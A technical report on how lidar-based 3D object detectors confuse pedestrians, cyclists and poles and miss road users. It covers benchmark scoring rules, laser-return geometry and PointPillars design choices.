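# How lidar-based 3D object detectors fail: confusion between pedestrians, cyclists and poles, and missed road users

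## How a lidar detector labels objects and how its errors are counted

A lidar-based 3D object detector is a program that takes distance measurements from a laser scanner, called a lidar, and produces 3D boxes, each with a class such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. The lidar usually sits on the roof of the vehicle, alongside cameras and often radar. A self-driving car's planning software decides when to brake and where to steer partly from the detector's boxes, so errors in them can cause driving errors.

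A single street scene can contain every type of error this report covers. A pedestrian waits at the kerb, a cyclist rides along the lane, a lamp pole stands on the pavement, and a second pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van with only their head and one shoulder visible to the scanner. The detector may put a cyclist box on the waiting pedestrian or a pedestrian box on the cyclist. Either mistake is a class confusion, in which the box is on a real object and in the right place but has the wrong class. A pedestrian box around the pole is a background error, because a pole belongs to none of the detector's classes. If the person behind the van gets no box, that is a missed detection, or false negative. A false alarm, or false positive, is any predicted box that matches no labelled object of its own class, such as the box on the pole or the cyclist box on the pedestrian.

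### From laser pulses to boxes

A lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a reflection that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse left has covered 60 m out and back, and the surface is 30 m away. That distance and the direction of the beam determine the position of one point in space. Each reflection is called a return, and the returns from one or more scans make up a point cloud.

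Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe a typical research scanner in *Vision meets Robotics*. It has 64 beams, rotates ten times a second and measures distance to within 2 cm. One full scan, or sweep, yields about 120,000 points, each with three coordinates and a reflectance value, which records how strongly the surface sent the light back. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) also record how far each returning pulse has stretched in time, because a weak and stretched return often comes from dust, fog or rain. Some newer scanners, including the one used for *AevaScenes* (2026), measure how fast a surface is moving towards or away from the sensor. None of these measurements includes colour, which a human would use first to tell a person in a red coat from a grey pole in a photograph. The two can still differ in shape, reflectance and perhaps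 motion.

The detector then has to turn a loose, mostly empty set of points into boxes. PointPillars, which Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, introduced and which many later studies use as a baseline, shows the usual steps:

1. The program divides the ground into a grid, here of squares 16 cm wide, and groups the points that lie above each square. About 97% of the squares in a typical scan are empty.
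2. A small neural network converts the points in each occupied square into a list of numbers, called features. Back in their places on the grid, the features form something like an image of the street from above, the bird's-eye view. A larger network then combines information from neighbouring squares.
3. At each location the last part of the network scores a set of anchors, which are boxes of preset size for each class. It also adjusts their position, size and heading. The pedestrian anchor is 0.6 m wide and 0.8 m long, the cyclist anchor 0.6 m wide and 1.76 m long, and both are 1.73 m high.
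4. Several anchors usually settle on the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it too much.

The remaining boxes each have a class and a confidence score. The user must choose a confidence threshold and discard the boxes that score below it. A low threshold keeps more detections of half-hidden people, but also more poles mistaken for people.

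### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct.

Suppose annotators have labelled ten pedestrians and five cyclists on a street with many poles. The detector labels seven pedestrians correctly, labels one as a cyclist and produces no box for the other two. It labels four cyclists correctly and one as a pedestrian. It also puts a pedestrian box on one pole.

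| Class | Labelled | Predicted | Correct | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 70% | 78% |
| Cyclist | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

The detector made five mistakes, but the table lists seven errors: four misses and three false alarms. The extra two come from the class confusions, because benchmarks score each class separately. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) states this explicitly for its dataset. When the program scores pedestrians, it checks only pedestrian boxes, finds none on the eighth pedestrian and records a miss. When it scores cyclists, it finds a cyclist box with no cyclist under it and records a false alarm. The two entries aren't linked, so a pedestrian recall of 70% doesn't show that one of the three "missed" people did have a box, and a cyclist precision of 80% doesn't show that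 the false cyclist was a real person.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by going down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident and averaging precision over all levels of recall. In the formula that Sun and colleagues use, the precision at recall *r* is the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one:

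AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

If the pole ranks fifth by confidence among the nine pedestrian boxes above and the mislabelled cyclist ranks eighth, precision is 100% up to a recall of 40%, then 86% up to 60% and 78% up to 70%. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector misses the last three people at every threshold. The AP is 65. It would fall to 59 if the pole were the most confident box and rise to 69 if it were the least confident. AP thus penalises high-confidence false alarms more than low-confidence ones, and missed people limit how high it can go. It does not distinguish a pole from a cyclist among the false alarms, so researchers who want to know which errors a detector makes have to sort them in a separate step, often into finer categories than the ones used here. The mean of AP over all classes, mAP, gives even less detail about errors.

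In October 2019, KITTI, the oldest of the main benchmarks, went from sampling precision at 11 levels of recall to 40, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The first of the 11 levels was zero recall, and one correct, confident box was enough to earn full credit there, which was worth one eleventh of the total. Simonelli (2019), in *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection*, pointed out that a single detection could therefore earn an AP of about 9%, up to three times what some published camera-based methods had scored.

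Some studies use a fixed threshold because it gives plain counts. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) uses the threshold that best balances precision and recall for each detector. For pedestrians, the lidar detector TransFusion-L had 85% recall and 82% precision, while PointPillars, an older design, had 63% recall and 71% precision. A box had to have the right class to count as a match, so the pedestrians counted as missed (15% for TransFusion-L and 37% for PointPillars) include any that had a box of another class.

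### The three main datasets

Much of the published evidence on these errors comes from three public collections of recorded drives: KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. They use different scanners and, more importantly for counting errors, leave out different objects.

Geiger and colleagues recorded the KITTI data around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight in the autumn of 2011, with one 64-beam lidar. Annotators labelled eight classes, and the detection benchmark scores three: car, pedestrian and cyclist. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* sorts objects into difficulty levels by how they appear in the camera image. Easy objects are fully visible and at least 40 pixels tall. Moderate objects may be partly hidden and as small as 25 pixels tall. Hard objects have the same minimum height but may be "difficult to see". The official ranking uses the moderate level. Annotators labelled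 only what the front camera could see, so researchers normally discard lidar points outside that view. The benchmark does not count false alarms as errors if they fall in a "don't care" area or are too small in the image, nor does it count a pedestrian box on a seated person.

The nuScenes data come from Boston and Singapore and include driving at night and in rain. The car carried one lidar with 32 beams, six cameras and five radars. Sun and colleagues count an average of 34,000 points per nuScenes scan, against 177,000 in their own Waymo data. Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 classes, then merged or dropped classes to get the ten that the benchmark scores. They merged adults, children, police officers and construction workers into "pedestrian". They dropped wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, so the benchmark does not penalize a detector for missing them. Unlike KITTI's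 "cyclist", the class "bicycle" includes parked bicycles without riders.

Distance limits exclude many more objects from scoring. The official settings, which the software library d3d reproduces, stop scoring cars at 50 m, pedestrians and bicycles at 40 m, and traffic cones and barriers at 30 m. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes validation set, while *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives roughly 122,000 within range. The two papers may also filter the labels differently, but the range limits appear to remove about a third of all labelled objects. The scoring also ignores bicycle racks and everything in them.

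Such choices can change a score greatly. In an early result, Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars on nuScenes and obtained an AP of about 1% for bicycles. When they restricted both the labels and the predictions to roads and pavements, the same detector's AP rose to 30%. Their explanation is that bicycles away from the road tend to be parked and partly hidden. The first figure would badly mislead a reader who wants to know about cyclists in traffic.

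Waymo, the robotaxi company, recorded its dataset in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View with five lidars per car. Annotators labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs up to 75 m away. Cyclists are scarce, with 67,000 boxes against 2.8 million for pedestrians. Unlike KITTI, Waymo defines difficulty mainly by the lidar data. Waymo's *3D Detection* assigns an object with more than five lidar points to LEVEL_1 unless an annotator marked it as hard. LEVEL_2 scores also count the marked objects and those with one to five points. In the 2019 baseline of Sun and colleagues, a PointPillars model reached an AP of 47 for pedestrians beyond 50 m at LEVEL_1 and 38 at LEVEL_2. These results are out of date as a measure of detectors, but they show how much the objects with few points, which LEVEL_1 omits, affect the score.

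Waymo's scores exclude objects with no lidar points. For nuScenes, the detection toolkit MMDetection3D normally treats a box as valid only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point. This is fair to the detector, which cannot find what the sensor did not measure, but it means that a pedestrian completely hidden by a van does not count as a miss. Published miss rates therefore understate how many people the car fails to perceive.

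The list of classes also determines what counts as background. A bollard is background in all three datasets, but it is a class in Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*, a benchmark with 26 classes and scoring out to 150 m. A pedestrian box on a bollard is therefore a class confusion in that benchmark. Traffic cones are a class in nuScenes and background in KITTI.

### When does a box match an object?

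A predicted box almost never matches the annotator's box exactly, so every benchmark needs a rule for how close it must be. *LET-3D-AP* (2022), which proposes a more tolerant metric for camera-based detection, describes the two main rules. KITTI and Waymo use intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Both require an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars or other vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground.

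The difference is large for people because they are narrow. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 m square seen from above, and the predicted box has the same size and height but is shifted by a distance *d* along one side, the overlap area is 0.7 × (0.7 − *d*) and the IoU is (0.7 − *d*) / (0.7 + *d*). The IoU drops below 0.5 once *d* exceeds 0.23 m. Even with a lenient threshold of 0.3, the match fails at about 0.38 m.

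| Position error | IoU | IoU of at least 0.5 (KITTI, Waymo) | IoU of at least 0.3 | Centres within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.75 | match | match | match |
| 0.30 m | 0.40 | no match | match | match |
| 0.40 m | 0.27 | no match | no match | match |
| 1.00 m | 0 | no match | no match | match |

A vertical error in the box's position leaves less room for horizontal error. If the predicted box for a person 1.7 m tall sits 17 cm too high, the horizontal error allowed at an IoU threshold of 0.5 shrinks from 23 cm to 18 cm. The tolerance is larger along the length of a car, where a 3.9 m box can be off by almost 0.7 m before the IoU falls below 0.7.

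Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance because a small shift can leave a pedestrian or bicycle box with no overlap. They compute AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and take the mean. They also use the 2 m limit to select the boxes for which they separately measure errors in size, heading and speed. Kuznietsov and colleagues use only the 2 m limit to decide whether a detector found a pedestrian. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* describes the benefit as separating finding an object from measuring its extent, because a sparse point cloud often has too little information to measure extent.

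The distance tolerance can hide errors on a crowded pavement. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 m from a pole, and the detector misses the pedestrian but puts a pedestrian box on the pole. With a 2 m limit, the box matches the pedestrian and counts as a correct detection. The overlap rule correctly counts one miss and one false alarm, but it is too strict in other cases. If a pedestrian's box is 0.3 m out of place, it also counts a miss and a false alarm, even though a car that braked for the box would be braking for a real person in almost the same spot.

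The matching rule also affects which errors count as class confusion. A cyclist box with the PointPillars anchor dimensions, centred on a pedestrian box with the pedestrian anchor dimensions, has an IoU of only 0.8 / 1.76, or 0.45. Unless the detector had shortened the cyclist box, a study that requires an IoU of 0.5 would count this as a missed pedestrian and an unrelated false alarm, while a study that uses centre distance would count it as a class confusion.

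*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection* (Ma, 2023) scored camera-based detectors on KITTI with nuScenes-style metrics and on nuScenes with KITTI-style metrics. It found that the choice of metric is the main reason designs that lead one benchmark do poorly on the other. The experiment did not cover lidar detectors, whose position errors are smaller, so the effect on them is probably weaker for cars. It may still matter for pedestrians, where the margin for position error is 23 cm.

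Studies therefore differ in what they count as a miss. If the pedestrian behind the van is 45 m away, with three returns on the head and shoulder, and the detector produces no box, this is a miss under Waymo's LEVEL_2 score but not under its LEVEL_1 score. It doesn't count in the nuScenes score because the pedestrian is beyond 40 m. On KITTI, whether it counts depends on the pedestrian's height in the front camera's image and on how the annotator judged the occlusion.

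## What geometry predicts: how many laser returns a person, a bicycle and a pole produce

The pedestrian behind the van had only three returns. A short calculation predicts the number of returns from an object's size, its distance and the angles between neighbouring laser beams. The result is a rough guide to how much shape information any detector gets from a single sweep.

### The formula

A rotating lidar samples its surroundings on a grid of angles. Each laser points up or down at a fixed angle and traces one horizontal row as the scanner turns. The lasers fire at regular intervals, which divides each row into columns. An object of height *h* and width *w* at a distance *R* covers an angle of about 57.3 *h*/*R* degrees vertically and 57.3 *w*/*R* degrees horizontally. Dividing these angles by the vertical spacing δᵥ and the horizontal spacing δₕ gives the number of rows and columns that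 land on the object, and their product is the number of returns:

N ≈ (57.3 *h* / *R* δᵥ) × (57.3 *w* / *R* δₕ)

The numbers of rows and columns of returns on an object are each inversely proportional to its distance, so the total number of returns is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. An object twice as far away produces a quarter as many returns.

KITTI's 64-beam scanner was a Velodyne HDL-64E. The *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual* lists a vertical spacing of 1/3° from 2° above the horizon to 8.33° below it, and a horizontal spacing of 0.17° at ten rotations a second. Geiger and colleagues give a horizontal spacing of 0.09°, but this matches the manual's value for five rotations a second and would imply about 256,000 points per sweep, twice what they recorded.

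For a 32-beam scanner, Velodyne's *HDL-32E* (2019) lists a vertical spacing of 1.33° and about 695,000 points a second. At 20 rotations a second, the speed used for nuScenes, this gives a horizontal spacing of 0.33°. The 64-beam scanner puts almost eight times as many returns on the same object with only twice as many beams, because its beams are four times closer together near the horizon and it turns half as fast.

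The table below uses the PointPillars anchor sizes for the pedestrian and the cyclist, and a pole 0.3 m thick and 5 m tall. The scanner is 1.73 m above the road, as on the KITTI car. Each cell gives the number of returns, with rows × columns in brackets.

| Object | Lidar | 10 m | 25 m | 50 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, or cyclist head-on | 64-beam | 590 (30 × 20) | 95 (12 × 8.0) | 24 (5.9 × 4.0) | 9 (3.7 × 2.5) |
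| | 32-beam | 78 (7.5 × 10) | 12 (3.0 × 4.2) | 3 (1.5 × 2.1) | 1 (0.9 × 1.3) |
| Cyclist from the side | 64-beam | 1,740 (30 × 58) | 280 (12 × 23) | 69 (5.9 × 12) | 27 (3.7 × 7.3) |
| | 32-beam | 230 (7.5 × 31) | 36 (3.0 × 12) | 9 (1.5 × 6.1) | 4 (0.9 × 3.8) |
| Pole | 64-beam | 360 (36 × 10) | 71 (18 × 4.0) | 24 (12 × 2.0) | 12 (9.7 × 1.2) |
| | 32-beam | 81 (15 × 5.2) | 18 (8.6 × 2.1) | 4 (4.3 × 1.0) | 2 (2.7 × 0.7) |

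The fractions are averages, so a pedestrian with 1.5 rows sometimes gets one row and sometimes two, depending on where the beams fall. At 80 m, neighbouring beams of the 32-beam scanner are 1.86 m apart, so a person 1.73 m tall can stand between two of them and produce no returns.

The figures are also too high for people and bicycles, because they treat every object as a solid rectangle. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the error. It recorded cars and bicycles passing at 10 km/h, using four scanners with 16 to 128 beams mounted in turn on the same roadside bracket. A bicycle at about 20 m produced roughly as many points as a car at 40 m, so at equal distance it would produce about a quarter as many. Along a straight road, most of these views are from nearly in front or behind. If the end of a car covers about 2.5 m², the bicycle and rider return as many points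 as a solid surface of about 0.6 m², or 60% of the area of the rectangle in the table.

Cui and colleagues also found that annotators couldn't reliably determine an object's size, position and heading from a single sweep with fewer than 40 returns on the object. By the formula, a pedestrian produces fewer than 40 returns beyond 38 m with the 64-beam scanner and beyond 14 m with the 32-beam one. A detector can still find a person with fewer returns, and measured recall by distance, covered in a later section, is a better guide to whether it will. One early pedestrian detector, in *MODISSA* (2021), worked reasonably well up to 22 m with a 64-beam scanner, where the formula gives about 120 returns.

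### Which features survive with distance

To tell a person from a bicycle or a pole, a detector needs returns on the parts that differ, not just enough returns in total. These parts are the legs, the wheels, the length of the bicycle and the part of the pole above head height. A part that spans fewer than two rows or columns of returns appears as at most a dot or a line of unknown thickness. The next table gives the distance at which each part spans only two rows or columns.

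| Feature | Size | 64-beam | 32-beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leg | 0.15 m wide | 25 m | 13 m |
| Bicycle wheel | 0.7 m high | 60 m | 15 m |
| Pole above head height | 3.3 m high | beyond the sensor's range | 70 m |
| Extra length of a bicycle from the side | 1.16 m more than a pedestrian's width | beyond the sensor's range | 100 m |

At 10 m, the 64-beam scanner's returns are 3 cm apart horizontally and 6 cm vertically, close enough to outline legs, arms and wheels. The 32-beam scanner puts two or three columns of returns on each leg, but its rows are 23 cm apart and only three of them cross a wheel. At 25 m, only three of its rows hit a person, perhaps at the shins, waist and chest. The 64-beam scanner can still detect the gap between the legs of someone in mid-stride at that distance.

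With the 64-beam scanner, a pedestrian at 50 m is an upright patch of returns with six rows and four columns. A cyclist seen from the side is three times as wide. At 80 m the cyclist still spans seven columns, compared with two or three for the pedestrian, so length remains visible at much greater distances than legs or wheels. With the 32-beam scanner, the cyclist is usually a single row of about four returns at 80 m.

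Height is the difference between a pole and a person that stays detectable at the longest range. The 64-beam scanner's view extends to 2° above the horizon, so six rows of beams pass above a person whose head is level with the scanner. A 5 m pole reaches all six rows out to about 90 m. Height doesn't help with bollards and other short posts, or where a sign or leaves hide the upper part of the pole.

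Width is less reliable. The pole is half as wide as the pedestrian's box, but at 50 m the difference is only two columns of returns against four. A slim person standing sideways with their arms down may be little wider than the pole. The total number of returns does not separate them either, because both objects produce about 24 at 50 m. The pole's returns form a strip of twelve rows and two columns, but seen from above, the rows overlap and both objects become small, dense spots.

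*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) derives the same row and column counts and tests whether posts and tree trunks stand out in a map of point density from above. They did at close range, but so did a person standing near the lidar.

Even a single row of points can be almost as useful as a full point cloud for detecting people at short range, if it reaches their legs. *2D vs. 3D LiDAR-based Person Detection on Mobile Robots* (Jia, Hermans and Leibe, 2021) compared a detector that uses a full 3D point cloud with one that uses a single row at lower-leg height. The flat scan had about 1,091 points per turn, or one every 0.33°. When trained only on the robot's own data, the two detectors had almost the same AP for locating people to within half a metre, 77 for the flat scan and 78 for the 3D one, among people whose legs the flat scan could reach. When the test also included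 people whose legs were out of view, the flat scan scored 48 and the 3D one 70. The robot worked close to people, and its flat-scan detector also used earlier scans, so the result doesn't carry over to a pedestrian at 50 m. It does suggest that legs are a strong cue at short range and that detection gets much worse when they are out of view.

### Why a head-on cyclist resembles a pedestrian

A cyclist seen from the side is about three times as wide as a pedestrian. From directly in front or behind, the bicycle's length lies along the laser beams, so the rider's shoulders and the handlebars determine the width. The PointPillars anchors are 0.6 m wide and 1.73 m high for both classes, so the formula gives them identical outlines from these angles.

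A small turn is enough to make a bicycle look wider than a pedestrian. If the bicycle points θ degrees away from the line to the scanner, its box appears 0.6 cos θ + 1.76 sin θ metres wide, which is 0.9 m at 10° and 1.4 m at 30°. Up to about 7°, the box looks no wider than the 0.8 m long box of a pedestrian walking across the view. Many of the cyclists closest to a car's path are within this range. For example, a cyclist 25 m ahead, riding parallel to the car and 2 m to one side, points less than 5° away from the line to the scanner.

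Lidar measures distance as well as outline, and the front wheel of an oncoming bicycle is more than half a metre closer to the scanner than the rider's chest. The scanner's typical error is 2 cm, so it can easily measure that difference if a beam hits the wheel. But a tyre 5 cm wide and 0.7 m high produces about 20 returns from the 64-beam scanner at 10 m, three at 25 m and fewer than one at 50 m. The 32-beam scanner gets about three at 10 m and usually none at 25 m.

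*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (Schäfer, Alrifaee and Hashemi, 2025) reports this error in a roadside experiment. One lidar, fixed 5.9 m above the ground on a university campus, tracked moving objects up to 30 m away. The program estimates each object's length and width over successive sweeps and compares them with the typical dimensions of each class, without using a neural network. It gave 47 of 48 real tracks the right class for most of their duration. The other track was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, whom it classified as a pedestrian.

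The explanation fits the geometry, but one error is not enough to estimate an error rate. Nineteen of the tracks appear to come from passes by a single test car, so 47 out of 48 is a poor guide to accuracy on cyclists. The experiment also couldn't test for confusion between people and poles, because Schäfer and colleagues marked the fixed objects by hand and removed them first.

The result may not transfer directly to cars. A sensor 5.9 m up scans a nearby bicycle from above and captures more of its length than a scanner on a car roof, so classification should be harder from a car. But the program classified objects only by length and width, whereas a trained detector can also use height and the arrangement of the points.

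### Behind a parked car

An obstacle removes returns from the bottom up, because a roof-mounted scanner looks over it. If the scanner is at height *H* and the far edge of the obstacle is at height *c* and distance *D*, an object at distance *R* is out of view up to a height of

*H* − (*H* − *c*) × *R* / *D*

A parked car with its far edge at 20 m would hide part of the pedestrian at 25 m. If the pedestrian stands behind the bonnet, which is 1 m high, the car hides the lowest 0.8 m, or almost half of their body. The returns drop from 95 to about 50 for the 64-beam scanner, and from 12 to six or seven for the 32-beam scanner. If they stand behind the roof, which is 1.5 m high, only the top 29 cm is visible. A head 20 cm wide then produces about five returns from the 64-beam scanner and, on average, fewer than one from the 32-beam scanner. Raising the scanner by half a metre would expose another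 12 cm. A pedestrian behind a van taller than the scanner can be seen only around the side of the van.

The bonnet reduces the number of returns and also hides the parts that distinguish the classes. When a cyclist is seen from the side, it blocks both wheels and most of the frame, leaving a torso and arms that look much like a pedestrian's. It also hides a pedestrian's legs. The pole keeps all its rows above head height, so here it should remain easier to recognise than either person.

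Cui and colleagues measured the effect of occlusion by driving a car behind a stationary one. While partly hidden, the car lost a median of 52% of its points with the 16-beam scanner and 78% to 90% with the other three. It came back into view at nearly the same place for all four scanners, because the obstacle's position determines what is visible, regardless of the number of beams. But more beams leave more points on the visible part. The 80- and 128-beam scanners sometimes kept tens or hundreds of points, while the other two at times fell to single or low double digits.

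### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that every laser pulse that hits an object produces a return. Dark surfaces reflect less light, and the manual for the 64-beam scanner lists a range of 120 m for surfaces that reflect about 80% of the light but only 50 m for surfaces that reflect 10%. A person in a dark coat at 80 m might therefore produce no returns instead of the nine in the table. Water can make this worse. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) includes a scan from a rainy day in which a black car has almost no points, while a white car beside it has a normal number. Lidar supplies its own light, so night has little effect on the number of returns. Cui and colleagues found that typical point counts on cars differed by less than 4% between day and night.

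The formula also leaves out the strength of each return. A bicycle reflector or a strip on a safety vest can send back far more light than cloth or painted metal of the same size and shape.

The number of beams is a poor measure of what a scanner can resolve, because beams are often unevenly spaced. Velodyne's *ULTRA Puck* (2018) also has 32 beams, but its finest vertical spacing is 0.33° instead of 1.33°. At that spacing, a pedestrian at 50 m gets six rows of returns instead of one or two. Cui and colleagues found that their 80- and 128-beam scanners put nearly the same number of points on cars, because the extra 48 beams all point above the horizon. They also calculated that spacing the 80 beams evenly would reduce the rows on a car at 20 m from 43 to 14. Later sections describe tests that measure how such differences affect detection by removing beams from recorded scans.

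Laser beams also widen with distance. According to a Velodyne drawing of a 16-beam scanner, each beam spreads by about 3 milliradians horizontally and 1.5 vertically, so at 50 m it covers a patch about 15 cm wide and 8 cm high. A beam this wide can hit a spoke or thin tube that a perfectly narrow beam would miss, though the return may be weak. It can also hit the edge of a person and the wall behind them at once, which blurs the person's outline.

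Many detectors combine several sweeps. The nuScenes rules allow data from the preceding half second, or about ten sweeps, which would raise the number of returns a 32-beam lidar gets from a pedestrian at 50 m from three to about 30. If neither the car nor the pedestrian moves, the beams strike the same heights each time, so the gaps between rows remain. If the pedestrian is walking across the view at 1.5 m/s, the returns spread over about 0.7 m more, and the combined shape is about 1.5 m long, not much shorter than a bicycle. The nuScenes data include a time for each point, so a detector can in principle distinguish a moving pedestrian from a longer object and use the spread to estimate speed.

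## Where detector design makes people, cyclists and poles hard to separate

At 40 m from the KITTI car's 64-beam scanner, a tree trunk 30 cm thick, like the pole in the previous section, produces about as many returns as a pedestrian at the same distance and differs mainly in height and width. Whether a detector can use those differences depends on which points it discards, how it summarises the rest and how its designers trained it.

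PointPillars is a useful example of these steps because Lang and colleagues published almost all of its settings and later software reuses many of them. The team trained one network for cars and another for both pedestrians and cyclists.

### What the program keeps of a pedestrian and a trunk

PointPillars first discards every point outside a fixed block of space. For pedestrians and cyclists, the block extends 48 m ahead of the scanner, 20 m to either side, 2.5 m down and 0.5 m up. It therefore cannot detect a person 50 m ahead, or one 25 m to the side at a junction. The car network covers 70 m ahead and 40 m to either side. Lang and colleagues gave the pedestrian and cyclist network a finer grid, and they note that its smaller area cancels out the extra computing time.

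The upper limit cuts off the tops of tall poles. The KITTI scanner is 1.73 m above the road, so the program discards everything more than 2.23 m above level ground. The anchors fit this mounting height, with the bottom of the car anchor 1.75 m below the scanner in the original design and 1.78 m below it in NVIDIA's version. A 5 m pole is cut to 2.23 m, only half a metre taller than the pedestrian anchor. This effect is inferred from the settings; Lang and colleagues neither discuss nor test it. The table gives estimates of how many rows of returns remain.

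| Distance | Pedestrian | 5 m trunk, before the cut | 5 m trunk, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| 25 m | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| 40 m | 7.4 | 13 | 9.6 |
| 48 m | 6.2 | 12 | 8.0 |

The cut removes nothing at distances up to about 14 m because the scanner's highest beam points only 2° above the horizon. At 48 m, it removes about four of the six rows above the pedestrian's head.

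Slopes change how far above the ground the cut falls, because the program measures height from the scanner, not the ground. If the road ahead climbs by 1% relative to the car, the ground at 40 m is 40 cm higher, and the cut falls 1.83 m above the ground. A trunk and a tall person then end at almost the same height. At 2%, the cut falls at 1.43 m and removes the person's head from the scan.

The program then sorts the remaining points into pillars 16 cm wide. At 40 m the pedestrian fills about four pillars side by side, with around ten returns in each, and the trunk fills two or three. Nine values describe each point: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its offset in three directions from the average of the pillar's points, and its horizontal offset in two directions from the pillar's centre. A pillar holds at most 100 points, and the program drops any excess at random. By the formula,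 this affects people only within about 13 m, where plenty of points remain.

A small network called a PointNet turns each point's nine values into 64 features. Each feature is a weighted sum of the nine values plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. For each feature, the program keeps only the largest value among the pillar's points. That value comes from the highest return if the feature's weight on height is positive, and from the lowest if it is negative.

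This step loses information about the middle of an object. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at one of the outermost points, so the points in between can affect the result only through the pillar's average. Two pillars with the same outermost points and the same average get identical features, even if one contains an unbroken surface and the other has a gap halfway up. Reflectance is one of the dimensions, so a single bright return from a reflector can still be an outermost point and affect the result directly.

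The object's outline is preserved better, because neighbouring pillars have different highest and lowest points. The pillars through a person's shoulders end lower than the one through the head, while all of the trunk's pillars end at the cut. But at 40 m the rows are 23 cm apart, so head and shoulders differ by about one row. The trunk and the pedestrian then differ by about two rows of height and one or two pillars of width.

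A 2D network of 16 layers processes the resulting grid, and each layer combines a cell with its eight neighbours. In the network for people, the first four layers keep the full 16 cm resolution and the rest use coarser grids. NVIDIA's version handles cars and pedestrians in one network and halves the resolution from the start, so a pedestrian covers fewer cells.

### Anchors that differ only in length

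At each grid cell, the network scores pedestrian and cyclist anchors, each in two perpendicular orientations, for a total of 300,000 anchors over the whole area. The two types have the same width and height, but the cyclist anchor is more than twice as long.

During training, the program compares these anchors with the annotators' boxes from above, ignoring height. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with a box exceeds 0.5, or if no other anchor fits that box better. It is a negative example if its IoU is below 0.35. The program leaves all other anchors out of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

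A cyclist anchor centred on a pedestrian and pointing the same way has an IoU of 0.45, so it falls between the thresholds. Cyclist anchors up to about 10 cm to the side or 60 cm ahead or behind also fall between them, making roughly nine grid positions in all. Taken literally, the rule lets the network predict any cyclist score at these anchors without penalty. A cyclist anchor at right angles to the pedestrian has an IoU of only 0.31 and counts as a negative example, so the network would still receive some training against classifying the pedestrian as a cyclist.

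This can happen only if the program compares cyclist anchors with pedestrian boxes, which Lang and colleagues do not specify. If it compares them only with cyclist boxes, their IoU is zero and they are all negative examples. MMDetection3D's *Source code for mmdet3d.models.dense_heads.anchor3d_head*, a later reimplementation, has a setting named "assign_per_class", which suggests that both methods are in use. The overlap of 0.45 shows how similar the two classes are in this design, but it does not prove that the training rule causes the confusion.

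The similarity also affects the final step, which removes overlapping boxes. PointPillars deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes if their IoU exceeds 0.5. A pedestrian box and a cyclist box on the same person, both close to their anchor sizes, have an IoU of only 0.45, so both can remain. A benchmark would then count one correct detection and one false alarm. The network also predicts a box's length separately from its class, and no term in the loss links the two, so it can shorten a cyclist box to the length of a pedestrian and keep the cyclist label.

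A stricter clean-up removes duplicate boxes but can also turn a detected person into a miss. *HVNet* (Ye, Xu and Cao, 2020) sets the limit for pedestrians and cyclists at an IoU of 0.02, so almost any overlap deletes the lower-scoring box. If two pedestrians walk side by side and each has a box 0.6 m wide, the detector deletes one box when their centres are less than 58 cm apart. With the PointPillars limit, it would do so only when they are less than 20 cm apart.

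### How training weights rare classes and look-alikes

Nearly all of the 300,000 anchors lie on empty ground or background. To keep them from dominating the training, Lang and colleagues use the focal loss, which gives little weight to anchors that the network already classifies well:

L = −α (1 − *p*)^γ log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, α is set to 0.25 and γ to 2. Suppose the network gives an empty patch of road a 1% chance of being a pedestrian, so *p* is 0.99, and gives a trunk a 70% chance, so *p* is 0.3. Without the factor (1 − *p*)², the trunk would contribute 120 times as much to the loss as the empty patch. With it, the ratio is almost 600,000, so a single confident mistake on a trunk outweighs all the empty anchors in the scan. The loss therefore strongly penalises confusing poles with people. If the errors persist, a more likely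 reason than the loss is that the remaining features differ too little between the two.

The constant α in focal loss sets the balance between objects and background. The original default of 0.25 gives anchors on objects a weight of 0.25 and all others 0.75. Ye and colleagues found that this default lowered the confidence scores of pedestrians and cyclists, so they raised α to 0.75 for those two classes. Their detector's bird's-eye-view mAP on KITTI at the moderate level rose only from 75.2 to 75.7. The change may matter more than this suggests for a car that uses a fixed confidence threshold, because the detector misses people who score below it. Raising α probably also raises the scores of poles that look like people.

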